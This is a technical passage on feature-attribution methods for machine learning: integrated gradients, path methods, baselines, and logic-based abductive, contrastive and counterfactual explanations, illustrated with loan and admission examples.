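Training can produce either network, depending on the random starting values, so a lender who retrained a model could get new reasons for identical decisions. That is a good argument for the axiom if the explanation is for an applicant, but an engineer who wants to know how a network computes its output might reasonably want different answers for f and g.

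### Adding up the slopes

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, looks at the slope all the way from the baseline to the instance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the output with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline to the instance, then multiplies that average by how far the feature moved. In the one-feature network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x scores 1, as it should. For both f and g, the output stays at 0 until halfway, then has a slope of 1 in the first feature and −1 in the second. The scores are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 in both networks. They must agree because slopes depend only on the function a network computes.

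Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output a fraction t of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that φ(0) = F(x′) and φ(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, φ′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating φ′ from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the IGᵢ, so the two are equal.

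Sundararajan and colleagues' proof assumes only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Integrated gradients can also be undefined if F isn't differentiable along the path. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions of bounded steepness, which include common networks, as long as the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

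In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line, and the developer checks that the scores come close to the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a chemistry network and found that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which wasn't fully combining the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classified questions, they found that the name "charles" pushed the classification towards yes-or-no. These findings are useful, but they were made by developers who knew the method, and the paper has no experiment with other users.

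### Paths and shared costs

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the instance. A path method integrates the slopes along some route γ(t) and gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt.

Every path satisfies completeness, by the same proof, but how the total is divided among the features depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and instance (1, 1). For a path drawn in the unit square, x₁'s score is the area below it and x₂'s score is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature 1/2. A path that runs along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Averaging the scores over all paths that change one feature at a time gives the fixed-baseline Shapley value.

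Economists already knew these methods. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan later used it to set prices for joint costs. Suppose several towns share a water system, and F(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x. Each town pays a price per unit of water equal to its marginal cost, averaged as all demands grow from zero in fixed proportion. The towns' total payments are the integrated gradients of F with a baseline of zero. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods.

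Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give very different scores. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and instance (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line between the two points, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

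### The loan rule along the diagonal

The lender's rule, (A AND B) OR C, has no gradient because its features are either 0 or 1. The formula F = C + AB − ABC extends the rule to values between 0 and 1 and agrees with it on all eight rows of the decision table. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three features equal t, which keeps the integrated gradients calculation short.

| Feature | Slope of F | Slope on the diagonal | Score |
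|---|---|---|---|
| A: income high | B − BC | t − t² | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B: debt low | A − AC | t − t² | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 |
| C: guarantor | 1 − AB | 1 − t² | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |

These equal the Shapley values with the zero baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain why in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides a product of powers of features among those features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. In C + AB − ABC every exponent is 1, so the two methods give the same attributions.

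The agreement depends on the formula. C + A²B − A²BC also matches the rule for every possible applicant, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Its integrated gradients are 1/6 for income, 1/12 for debt and 3/4 for the guarantor, so the guarantor now counts nine times as much as low debt instead of four times. The zero-baseline Shapley values don't change, because they use only the corners of the cube. A network trained on zeros and ones could have learned either formula, and its decisions would be the same. Implementation invariance doesn't require the two formulas to have the same attributions, because they differ at inputs that no applicant can have, such as an income value of 1/2.

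### Repairing the uniqueness claim

Two claims Sundararajan and colleagues made for their method are false as stated. The first is that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods came from Friedman's theorem on cost sharing. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) noticed that Friedman had considered a different class of functions. In cost sharing, the cost is zero when demand is zero and never falls when demand rises, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its features need negative scores too, which allows methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

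The problem appears when a path doubles back. For x₁x₂ again, a path can go once anticlockwise round the unit square before following the bottom edge and the right-hand side to (1, 1). The extra lap subtracts 1 from x₁'s score and adds 1 to x₂'s, so the final scores are −1 and 2. The method satisfies all four axioms, yet x₁ has a negative score although raising x₁ never lowers the output. No average over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction between baseline and instance, could produce this.

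Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the instance's values, no feature has a negative score. They then proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. In the proof, they rescale the features so that the baseline is zero, then add a linear function steep enough that the total never falls. This turns the model into a cost function to which Friedman's theorem applies, and linearity lets them subtract the added function's scores. The proof works for smooth models, and it extends to networks with ReLU and max units under a condition about the points where the model is not differentiable. Sundararajan and Najmi's earlier theorem singling out integrated gradients relied on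 the same results borrowed from cost sharing, and the new axiom repairs that theorem too.

Even with this repair, the axioms allow attributions along any monotone path and any average of those attributions, including the Shapley value. Symmetry preservation does not single out the straight line, as it was meant to, because it applies only when two interchangeable features have equal baseline values and equal input values. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in those cases and curved in all others, though they called their example artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), however, presents a practical method that bends the path to reduce noise in image attributions, and proves that the method preserves symmetry. Because the path depends on the model, the method generally does not satisfy linearity, since the sum of two models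 can have a path that neither model had.

### Four sets of axioms that do work

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four characterisations that do single out integrated gradients.

| Distinctive assumption | Other assumptions | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | The method uses a single monotone path | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
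| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) | Smooth models; ReLU networks need non-decreasing positivity as well, or a version of monotonicity without derivatives |
| Products divided by exponent | Scores for a model are the limit of the scores for its Taylor approximations | Models that equal their Taylor series near every point |

Sundararajan and Najmi's affine scale invariance requires that attributions not depend on the units in which features are measured, and it closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If we rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its value in the instance is 1, all features start and end at the same values. Symmetry then makes them move together along the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into a straight line from the baseline to the instance. The argument's weak point is that it assumes a single path,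 which excludes the Shapley value from the start. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this assumption by the computation it saves, but that practical advantage is not a reason to believe the method's scores.

If a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. Suppose a lender's score jumps from 0 to 1 when total income passes 100, and an applicant has 90 in wages and 20 in rental income. Integrated gradients gives wages 9/11 of the credit and rental income 2/11. Shapley gives them half each, because neither would have been enough alone. The axiom comes from settings where investors pool their money, and the proportional answer seems right there. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning. The equal split would be more useful to an applicant who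 is about to lose her tenant, because she would fall below the threshold without the rental income.

Symmetric monotonicity compares features across models. If one model responds to a feature at least as steeply as another model responds to some other feature, everywhere between the baseline and the instance, then the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as high as the second's. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate dividing products by exponent with x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where both features equal 2. Integrated gradients assigns x₁ 100/101 of the output, and they call Shapley's equal split naive. The equal split is less naive if the question is which features are necessary for the output, since setting either one to 0 makes the output 0.

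They doubt that any one method is best, and suggest that users look at the distinctive assumptions to see where integrated gradients is appropriate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, likewise limits each uniqueness result to the class of methods its proof considers.

### The baseline is still a free choice

All these theorems assume that the baseline x′ has already been chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to choose a baseline with an output near zero and no signal, which for images usually meant black. The baseline must lack signal because a photograph of a microscope with a few carefully altered pixels can also have a near-zero score for "elephant", and using it would leave traces of the microscope in the attributions. They acknowledged that an image of pure noise also has no signal, but preferred black partly because it may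 produce cleaner visualizations of the attributions. For text they used a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any valid input.

A black baseline has a well-known drawback. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits an integrated gradient into the distance from the baseline multiplied by the accumulated slopes, and for a black pixel that distance is zero. Black feathers therefore get a score of zero even if the network uses them to recognise a blackbird. The same happens on any monotone path, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value never changes along the way. By the repaired theorem, any method that satisfies those four axioms must give black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black. Symmetric monotonicity includes this requirement as an explicit clause. Giving the feathers credit requires changing the baseline or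 giving up an axiom.

The choice of baseline determines which question an attribution answers. A blurred baseline shows what the fine detail adds, and an average image shows what is unusual about this one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers it an advantage that an explicit baseline makes the question clear, though an average state, like the average output in SHAP, may never occur. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain how a network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A doctor is more likely to wonder why this eye got a worse grade than a healthy one, which requires a healthy retina as the baseline.

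Another option is to average over many baselines, such as the training images. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce dependence on any single baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues restated the axioms for this case. Completeness, for example, requires the scores to add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Integrated gradients satisfies the restated axioms for any distribution of baselines, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one distribution to another.

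*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) keeps the baseline but changes the path. Its motivating example is a set of photographs of black jets, where integrated gradients with a black baseline treats the jets as unimportant. The paper bends the path to avoid regions where the model's output changes steeply, so black pixels can change along the path and receive a score. It also proposes an axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. This would prevent a method from inflating one feature's score and offsetting it with an equally inflated negative one.

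The axiom is too strong, because features can have opposite effects on the output. For f = x₁ − x₂, going from (0, 0) to (2, 1), every path gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. Salek and Enguehard state a theorem that their paths always satisfy the axiom, but its proof assumes a path that follows the gradient from baseline to instance. No such path exists here, because the gradient of x₁ − x₂ points the same way everywhere, and that direction never leads from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Their method did do better than integrated gradients in an experiment on 100 photographs. Masking the top-scoring pixels lowered the predicted probability by more (0.27 against 0.21 on their summary measure), though each explanation took about 14 minutes instead of one second. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this kind of test.

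*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes the path follow a causal graph of the features. Completeness holds for any graph, but implementation invariance, symmetry preservation and linearity hold only under extra conditions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of a path from the division of credit along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, the integral is the only division their assumptions allow. The main assumption is that a feature's score depends only on that feature's own contributions at each point along the path. In a second model where the feature makes the same contributions and the others make none, completeness gives it the whole change in output, which is the integral of its contributions. By the main assumption, the feature must get the same score in the original model.

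Zhang and colleagues choose the path by finding how to move a distribution of reference images to the distribution of real images with as little total movement as possible, which gives each real image its own starting point. In the ideal case each path is a straight line, so the method is integrated gradients with a baseline matched to the image. It still depends on the choice of reference distribution and the measure of movement. Zhang and colleagues also compared their learned path, which is slightly curved, with a straight line between the same endpoints. The straight line did slightly better when they deleted the highest-scoring pixels, and the curved path did slightly better when they inserted them, so most of the method's effect probably comes from the baseline rather than the path.

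## Logical definitions: abductive and contrastive explanations

Shapley values and integrated gradients depend on a baseline, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use. The logical definitions of explanation don't need one. They formalize the kind of explanation the first two clerks gave the loan applicant, that her guarantor alone, or her high income and low debt together, ensured approval whatever her other features were.

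### Sets that guarantee and sets that overturn

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the definitions in their usual form. As before, v is the instance, π(v) is its prediction and F is the set of all possible inputs. A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then π(x) = π(v).

A weak abductive explanation X may contain unnecessary features. The set of all features always qualifies, because only the instance itself matches on all of them. An abductive explanation is a weak one that is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee.

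A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and π(x) ≠ π(v).

This means that changing only features in Y can change the prediction. A contrastive explanation is again a subset-minimal set with this property. The table applies both definitions to the applicant with a high income (A), low debt (B) and a guarantor (C).

| Set of features | Does fixing it guarantee approval? | Can changing it lead to rejection? |
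|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| A | no | no |
| B | no | no |
| C | yes | no |
| A, B | yes | no |
| A, C | yes | yes |
| B, C | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | yes | yes |

Her abductive explanations are {A, B} and {C}, and her contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}. No single feature is a contrastive explanation, which is what the adviser meant by "no single feature was decisive". In both columns, adding features to a set never turns a "yes" into a "no". This property, called monotonicity, holds for every model and makes the definitions practical to compute with.

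### Three names and two disputes

Two groups developed abductive explanations independently. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that estimate a probability and answer yes if it passes a threshold. Such a classifier computes a yes-or-no function of its features, however it calculates the probability. The researchers translated this function into a decision diagram, a compact flowchart of tests, and searched the diagram for minimal sets of features that, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant to the answer. They called these sets PI-explanations, after prime implicants, which in logic are minimal combinations of conditions that make a formula true.

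One of their examples shows how "subset-minimal" differs from "smallest". A university's classifier decides admission from whether a student has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. It admits a student for whom all four are true. Their table of decisions for all 16 combinations shows that work experience and good grades are enough for admission. So are a first application, a passed exam and good grades. Work experience, a first application and a passed exam are also enough. Removing any fact from one of these three sets would make it insufficient, so all three are subset-minimal, but only the first is smallest.

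In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) extended the idea to any model expressible as a set of constraints, including neural networks, and introduced the name "abductive explanation". In 2020 Darwiche and Hirth used a third name, "sufficient reason". They also defined the complete reason for a decision, a single formula from which one can read off all the sufficient reasons. An input satisfies the complete reason if the values it shares with the instance are enough to justify the decision.

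The word "abductive" is contested. In logic, abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it, as when a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. Ignatiev and colleagues treated the prediction as the observation, the feature values as the hypotheses and the model as the background theory. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, call this a misuse of the term, since abduction isn't generally restricted to the values of one sample. Marques-Silva replies that it fits the standard definition, which requires hypotheses that are consistent with the theory and, together with it, entail the observation. The values of an actual instance are always consistent with the model, and values that guarantee the prediction entail it. The reply is correct about the definition, but an abductive explanation selects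 among facts the lender already knows, such as the applicant's income, whereas a doctor infers an illness without knowing whether the patient has it.

The other dispute is whether contrastive explanations are prime implicates. A prime implicate of a formula is a minimal either-or statement that holds whenever the formula does. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, proved that contrastive explanations are the prime implicates of the complete reason, and called them necessary reasons. Marques-Silva writes that contrastive explanations are not prime implicates.

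Darwiche and Ji's theorem and Marques-Silva's claim can both be right, because the theorem is about the complete reason for a decision, while Marques-Silva compares contrastive explanations with the model itself. For example, a lender rejects an applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. Her contrastive explanations are {B} and {C}, because either low debt or a guarantor would have got her the loan. The lender's rule for rejection is "no guarantor, and either low income or high debt", so its prime implicates are "no guarantor" and "low income or high debt". The second matches neither of her contrastive explanations. The complete reason for her rejection is "high debt and no guarantor", and its prime implicates, "high debt" and "no guarantor", match her contrastive explanations exactly.

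### Why each family determines the other

To overturn a decision, one has to change at least one feature in every set of features that would guarantee it. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) gave the first formal definition of contrastive explanations and proved that they are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and vice versa. The proof relies on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct proof is short.

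Every weak abductive explanation X hits every contrastive explanation Y, meaning that the two share at least one feature. By the definition of a contrastive explanation, some input x differs from the instance only on features in Y and gets a different prediction. If X and Y shared no feature, x would match the instance on all of X and would have to get the same prediction, because X is a weak abductive explanation. This contradicts the choice of x.

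Now suppose that X is not a weak abductive explanation. Then some input matches the instance on X but gets a different prediction. This input differs from the instance only on features outside X, so those features form a weak contrastive explanation. They contain a subset-minimal contrastive explanation, which shares no features with X.

Together, the two steps show that the weak abductive explanations are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so the minimal ones coincide too. Conversely, the weak contrastive explanations are exactly the hitting sets of the abductive explanations. A set of features Y fails to be a weak contrastive explanation exactly when fixing every feature outside Y guarantees the prediction, which happens exactly when some abductive explanation shares no features with Y.

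In the loan example, a set that hits both {A, B} and {C} must contain C and at least one of A and B, which gives {A, C} and {B, C}. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also holds for a neural network.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues find an abductive explanation by starting with the whole instance and trying to remove one feature at a time.

1. Fix every feature at its value in the instance.
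2. Take the next feature and free it, keeping the rest of the current set fixed.
3. Ask a solver whether any input that matches the fixed features gets a different prediction.
4. If there is none, drop the feature for good. If there is one, put the feature back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn.

The solver, or oracle, is a general program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. Its input is the fixed feature values, the model written as constraints, and the requirement that the prediction be different. For a neural network built from ReLU units, the model's constraints are linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables that record which units are active. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the remaining fixed features guarantee the prediction.

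One pass is enough because of monotonicity. The algorithm keeps a feature when it finds that freeing it would allow an input with a different prediction. It only frees more features after that, so freeing the kept feature at the end would still allow the same input.

The table shows the algorithm running on the loan applicant in two different orders.

| Step | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
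| 1 | Free A: B and C guarantee approval, so drop A | Free C: A and B guarantee approval, so drop C |
| 2 | Free B: C guarantees approval, so drop B | Free A: B alone allows a rejection, so keep A |
| 3 | Free C: a rejection is possible, so keep C | Free B: A alone allows a rejection, so keep B |
| Result | {C} | {A, B} |

The algorithm returns {A, B} in the two orders that begin with C and {C} in the other four. It will return any given abductive explanation if it first tries to remove all the features outside it. Whether the applicant is told about her guarantor or about her income and debt therefore depends on the order, which is unrelated to her or to the lender's rule. A lender could choose the order that produces the kind of reason it prefers to give, and every explanation would still be correct.

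One could insist on a smallest explanation, which here is {C}. Ignatiev and colleagues compute one by using hitting sets. Their algorithm proposes a smallest candidate and uses the solver to find an input that defeats it, then requires later candidates to include at least one of the features that this input changed. Here the first candidate is the empty set, and an applicant with nothing in her favour defeats it. An applicant with only a high income defeats {A}, so the next candidate must contain B or C. An applicant with only low debt defeats {B}, so the next must also contain A or C. {C} meets all these requirements, and no input defeats it. Finding a smallest explanation is much harder in general, and insisting on one doesn't always settle the choice, since several explanations can tie for smallest.

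### Guarantees that cover too much or too little

An abductive explanation must hold for every input in F, including inputs that could never occur. Suppose everyone with a high income also has low debt. High income is then enough for approval in practice, but the definition still requires {A, B} because F includes applicants with high income and high debt, even though none exist.

The usual fix is to add constraints and require the prediction to stay the same only for inputs that satisfy them. With the constraint "high income implies low debt", the applicant's abductive explanations become {A} and {C}, and her only contrastive explanation is {A, C}. The hitting-set theorem still holds, because the proof works for any set of allowed inputs that includes the instance. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts such constraints from data. The guarantee then covers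 only inputs that satisfy the extracted constraints, and a pattern with no exceptions in the data may have exceptions elsewhere.

Constraints also raise again the question of whether an explanation should include features that the model ignores. In the earlier example, a model returns a person's income and ignores a second column that always equals it. Without constraints, the only abductive explanation is the income. With the constraint that the two columns are equal, the second column alone is also an abductive explanation, because its value determines the income. Whether it should count as one depends on the purpose of the explanation, as it did for conditional Shapley values.

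For numerical features, the guarantee often covers too little. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, give the example of a medical explanation that holds for patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old. It would be more informative to know that it holds from 175 to 185 cm and from 50 to 60 years. Earlier work widened each value into a range by small steps, checking the guarantee each time. Rocha Filho and colleagues instead use optimisation to compute how far each range can extend. They found that widening one feature's range as far as possible can leave little room for the others, so the order of the features matters here too. Their second method therefore holds some features back at first, and its explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases on average than those of their first method.

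Labbaf and colleagues object that even ranges treat each feature separately, while a network may respond to a relation between features, such as age and cholesterol. They allow an explanation to be any formula that guarantees the class. In a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, ordinary abductive explanations let 38% of the features vary and fixed the rest at their exact values. The new explanations fixed no feature at an exact value, but they contained 51 inequalities on average. Removing all the unnecessary inequalities left about four in the best case. An explanation of that length is short enough to read, but an inequality that combines several medical measurements is harder to understand than a list of values.

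### Shorter explanations with a threshold

Abductive explanations can be long. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports them for 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with an average of 27 features. The explanations averaged about 9 features for ensembles of decision trees and about 20 for small neural networks. A 20-feature explanation is correct and contains nothing unnecessary, but it hardly narrows down the features.

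Probabilistic abductive explanations accept a small risk of error in return for a shorter list. One chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold δ, and requires of a set X only that

P( π(x) = π(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, this is the ordinary definition, as long as every input has nonzero probability. With δ = 0.95, the prediction may change for up to 5% of the inputs that match X.

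Marques-Silva notes that the weak version of this definition isn't monotonic. For example, suppose the lender approves an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor, with the free features again treated as fair coins.

| Fixed features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| A | 3/4 |
| B | 1/2 |
| A, B | 1/2 |
| any set containing C | 1 |

With δ = 0.6, {A} passes but {A, B} fails, because fixing her high debt makes approval less likely. Fixing another feature can't weaken an absolute guarantee in this way, because it only removes inputs from a group that all get the same prediction. It can lower an average over the group if the removed inputs were the favourable ones.

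The deletion algorithm depends on monotonicity, so it can now go wrong. In the order C, A, B, it first tries to drop C, but {A, B} fails, so it keeps C. It then drops A and B and returns {C}. But C is unnecessary, since the empty set already passes with 5/8. An explanation that names no features is useless, which is a reason not to set δ below the model's overall rate of approval. The threshold also requires a choice of distribution over inputs, which the logical definitions had avoided, and a different distribution can change the probabilities and therefore the explanations.

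### Many explanations for one prediction

A prediction can have a very large number of abductive explanations, and an algorithm that returns only one omits the rest. One way to describe the whole collection is to identify which features are relevant, meaning they occur in at least one abductive explanation, and which are necessary, meaning they occur in all of them. All three of the first loan applicant's features are relevant and none is necessary. For the rejected applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor, the only abductive explanation is {B, C}, so her high income is irrelevant to the rejection.

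By the hitting-set theorem, a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, and necessary exactly when it is a contrastive explanation by itself. Darwiche and Ji describe a case from Darwiche and Hirth in which this matters. An applicant called Luna passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. The classifier admits her, and there are four abductive explanations:

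- exam, grades and hometown
- exam, work experience and hometown
- exam, previous application and hometown
- grades, work experience and hometown

Luna's hometown is in all four, so the classifier would have rejected an otherwise identical applicant from a poorer town. Darwiche and Ji therefore call the decision biased. A single abductive explanation would have listed her hometown as one of three features, and she couldn't have told that it was the indispensable one.

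Another response is to let users specify which explanation they want. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, treat a model as something like a database and an explanation as the answer to a query. An earlier language, FOIL, could compare sets of fixed features by containment but not by size. They proved that no FOIL query defines a smallest abductive explanation, even for decision trees. Their new language, Explainer, can also compare sizes, and it covers abductive and contrastive explanations, relevance, necessity and the smallest change that would alter a prediction. A related language, Opt-FOIL, computes an explanation that is minimal in an order the user defines.

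This replaces an accidental choice with an explicit one, which an auditor could inspect. But it only works for models with yes-or-no features and outputs. Whoever writes the query also still decides which explanation the applicant gets, and the applicant may not know that there was a choice.

### A guaranteed class without guaranteed confidence

Many classifiers also output a confidence with each prediction, and an abductive explanation guarantees nothing about it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) examines tree ensembles that add up the trees' outputs into a score, predict the positive class if the score is at least 0, and convert the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. A patient with a score of 5 is classified as positive with 99% confidence, and one with a score of 0.1 with 52%. The same abductive explanation can cover both patients, so a doctor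 may wrongly assume that everyone who matches it is an equally clear case.

Chagas and colleagues computed the lowest confidence among all the inputs that an explanation covers and found that it was often far below the confidence for the instance itself. They therefore let the user set a minimum and require every matching input to get the same class with at least that much confidence. This made the explanations only slightly longer. Unlike the probabilistic threshold δ, which applies to an average, this requirement applies to every matching input, so it is monotonic and deletion still works. The minimum can't exceed the model's confidence in the instance, because then even the full set of features would fail the requirement.

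### How contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ

A contrastive explanation is a set of features to change, without the values to change them to. With yes-or-no features this makes no difference, since each has only one other value. In another example from Darwiche and Ji, a university rejects an applicant with a low admissions test score, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. Grades and essay are a contrastive explanation, because the applicant would have been admitted with high grades and a passed essay. Changing the same two features to low grades and a passed essay would still have led to rejection.

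A counterfactual explanation is a specific alternative input, so it includes values. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues connect counterfactual and contrastive explanations through the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if it had been that τ, then ρ" is true when ρ holds in all the closest possible worlds where τ holds. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and the distance between two inputs can be the number of features on which they differ. Requiring ρ to hold in all the closest worlds is stricter than the requirement for a contrastive explanation, which needs only one input that gets a different prediction.

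Their worked example is the lender's rule, applied to the rejected applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. Two of the inputs that differ from hers in only one feature lead to approval, so the closest-world explanation is "if you had had low debt or a guarantor, you would have got the loan". Finding all the closest inputs can take a long time. In their experiments with tree ensembles, a single prediction had up to 17,697 of them, and the search hit its time limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases.

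Counting features also excludes changes that someone might prefer. The rejected university applicant could have got in just by passing the interview, so every closest input changes only the interview. An applicant who can't repeat the interview would rather hear about the essay and the grades, which together form a contrastive explanation but not a closest counterfactual.

Ignatiev and colleagues propose an intermediate kind of explanation, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It consists of the features to change, a witness (an actual input with the new values), and a support (the features that must stay as they are). The rejected loan applicant has two such explanations.

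| Change | Keep | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| debt to low | income high | approval with or without a guarantor |
| guarantor to yes | nothing | approval whatever the income and debt |

To construct one, they find a contrastive explanation with a witness, then run the deletion algorithm on the witness, trying to drop only the features that did not change. The features that remain are the support. The changed features never need testing because a contrastive explanation is already subset-minimal. If the witness's prediction didn't depend on fixing one of them, setting that feature back to its original value would still give the new prediction, so a smaller change would have been enough, contradicting minimality.

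The features to change are therefore the same as in a contrastive explanation, but the applicant also learns what to change them to and which of her present circumstances she must keep. A plain counterfactual doesn't tell her what to keep. If she is told only that an applicant with low debt would have been approved, she might take a lower-paid job with a less expensive commute to pay off her debt, and be rejected again. The drawback is that these explanations can be long. For half of the tree ensembles' predictions, changing one feature was enough, but the median support had seven features, and for the neural networks it had 17.

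### Axioms for explainers

All of these definitions assume that a solver can reason about the model. When the model is a black box or too large for a solver, one can check a set of features only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) sets out ten axioms for methods that do this, five of which matter most here, and shows exactly which combinations of the ten are possible.

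- Feasibility: an explanation consists of values that the instance has.
- Validity: no input in the sample matches the explanation and gets a different prediction.
- Success: every instance gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: no explanation contains a feature that it doesn't need, judged by the sample.
- Coherence: if two instances get different predictions, no possible input matches an explanation of each.

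Explanations are always coherent when the guarantee covers every input, because an input that matched explanations for two different predictions would have to get both predictions, which is impossible. Coherence can fail when the guarantee covers only a sample. Amgoud and colleagues give an example from a dataset of 101 zoo animals. Every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal, so giving milk is enough to explain why the antelope is classified as a mammal. Having feathers is likewise enough to explain why the crow is classified as a bird. An animal that has feathers and gives milk would have to be both, but the data contains no such animal, so both explanations hold in the sample.

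They proved that no method can satisfy Feasibility, Success, Irreducibility and Coherence together. A sample of four inputs is enough to show this.

| Input | P | Q | R | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

Any valid explanation of input 1 must include P = 1, because input 3 matches it on Q and R but gets the other prediction. P = 1 is also enough by itself, since no other input has it, so it is the only irreducible explanation. In the same way, input 4 forces the explanation of input 2 to be Q = 1. An input with P = 1 and Q = 1 would match both explanations, which violates Coherence. (Validity doesn't need to be assumed separately, because it follows from Feasibility, Success and Coherence.)

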